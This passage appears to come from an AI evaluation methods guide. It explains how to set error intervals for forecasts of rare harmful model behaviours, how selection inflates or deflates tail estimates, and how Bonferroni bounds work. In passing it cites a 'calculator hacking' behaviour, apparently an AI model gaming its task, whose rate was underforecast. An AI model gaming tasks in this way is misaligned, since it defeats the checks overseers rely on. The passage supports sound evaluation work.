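The interval should reflect the method's past errors as well as sampling error. For a severe harm, evaluators should take it from the actual record of those errors, including the worst ones, rather than assume a bell curve. If deployment simulation's errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median error of a factor of 1.5 would imply a 95% interval of about a factor of 3.2 either way. A forecast of 4 cases per 100,000 would then have a range of 1.2 to 13, below a limit of 20. But the forecast for calculator hacking was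 off by a factor of 21, which is five standard deviations out on that curve and should practically never happen. An error of that size would put the true rate at 84 per 100,000.

The highest of many tail estimates is likely to be too high, and the exaggeration is large because the errors are multiplicative. Suppose 40 behaviours all have a true rate of 1 in a million, and each rate is estimated independently with a standard error of a factor of 3. The highest estimate will typically be about 11 times too high, or 1 in 93,000. If a developer compares ten equally risky versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about five times too low. In both cases, the evaluator can estimate the selected rate again from new data.

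Upper bounds have to be higher if the evaluator wants all of them to hold at once. With the same standard error, a one-sided 95% bound for a single behaviour is about 6 times the estimate, and a Bonferroni correction for 40 behaviours raises it to about 28 times. A rule that requires every behaviour to pass needs no correction, so it can use the smaller bound.
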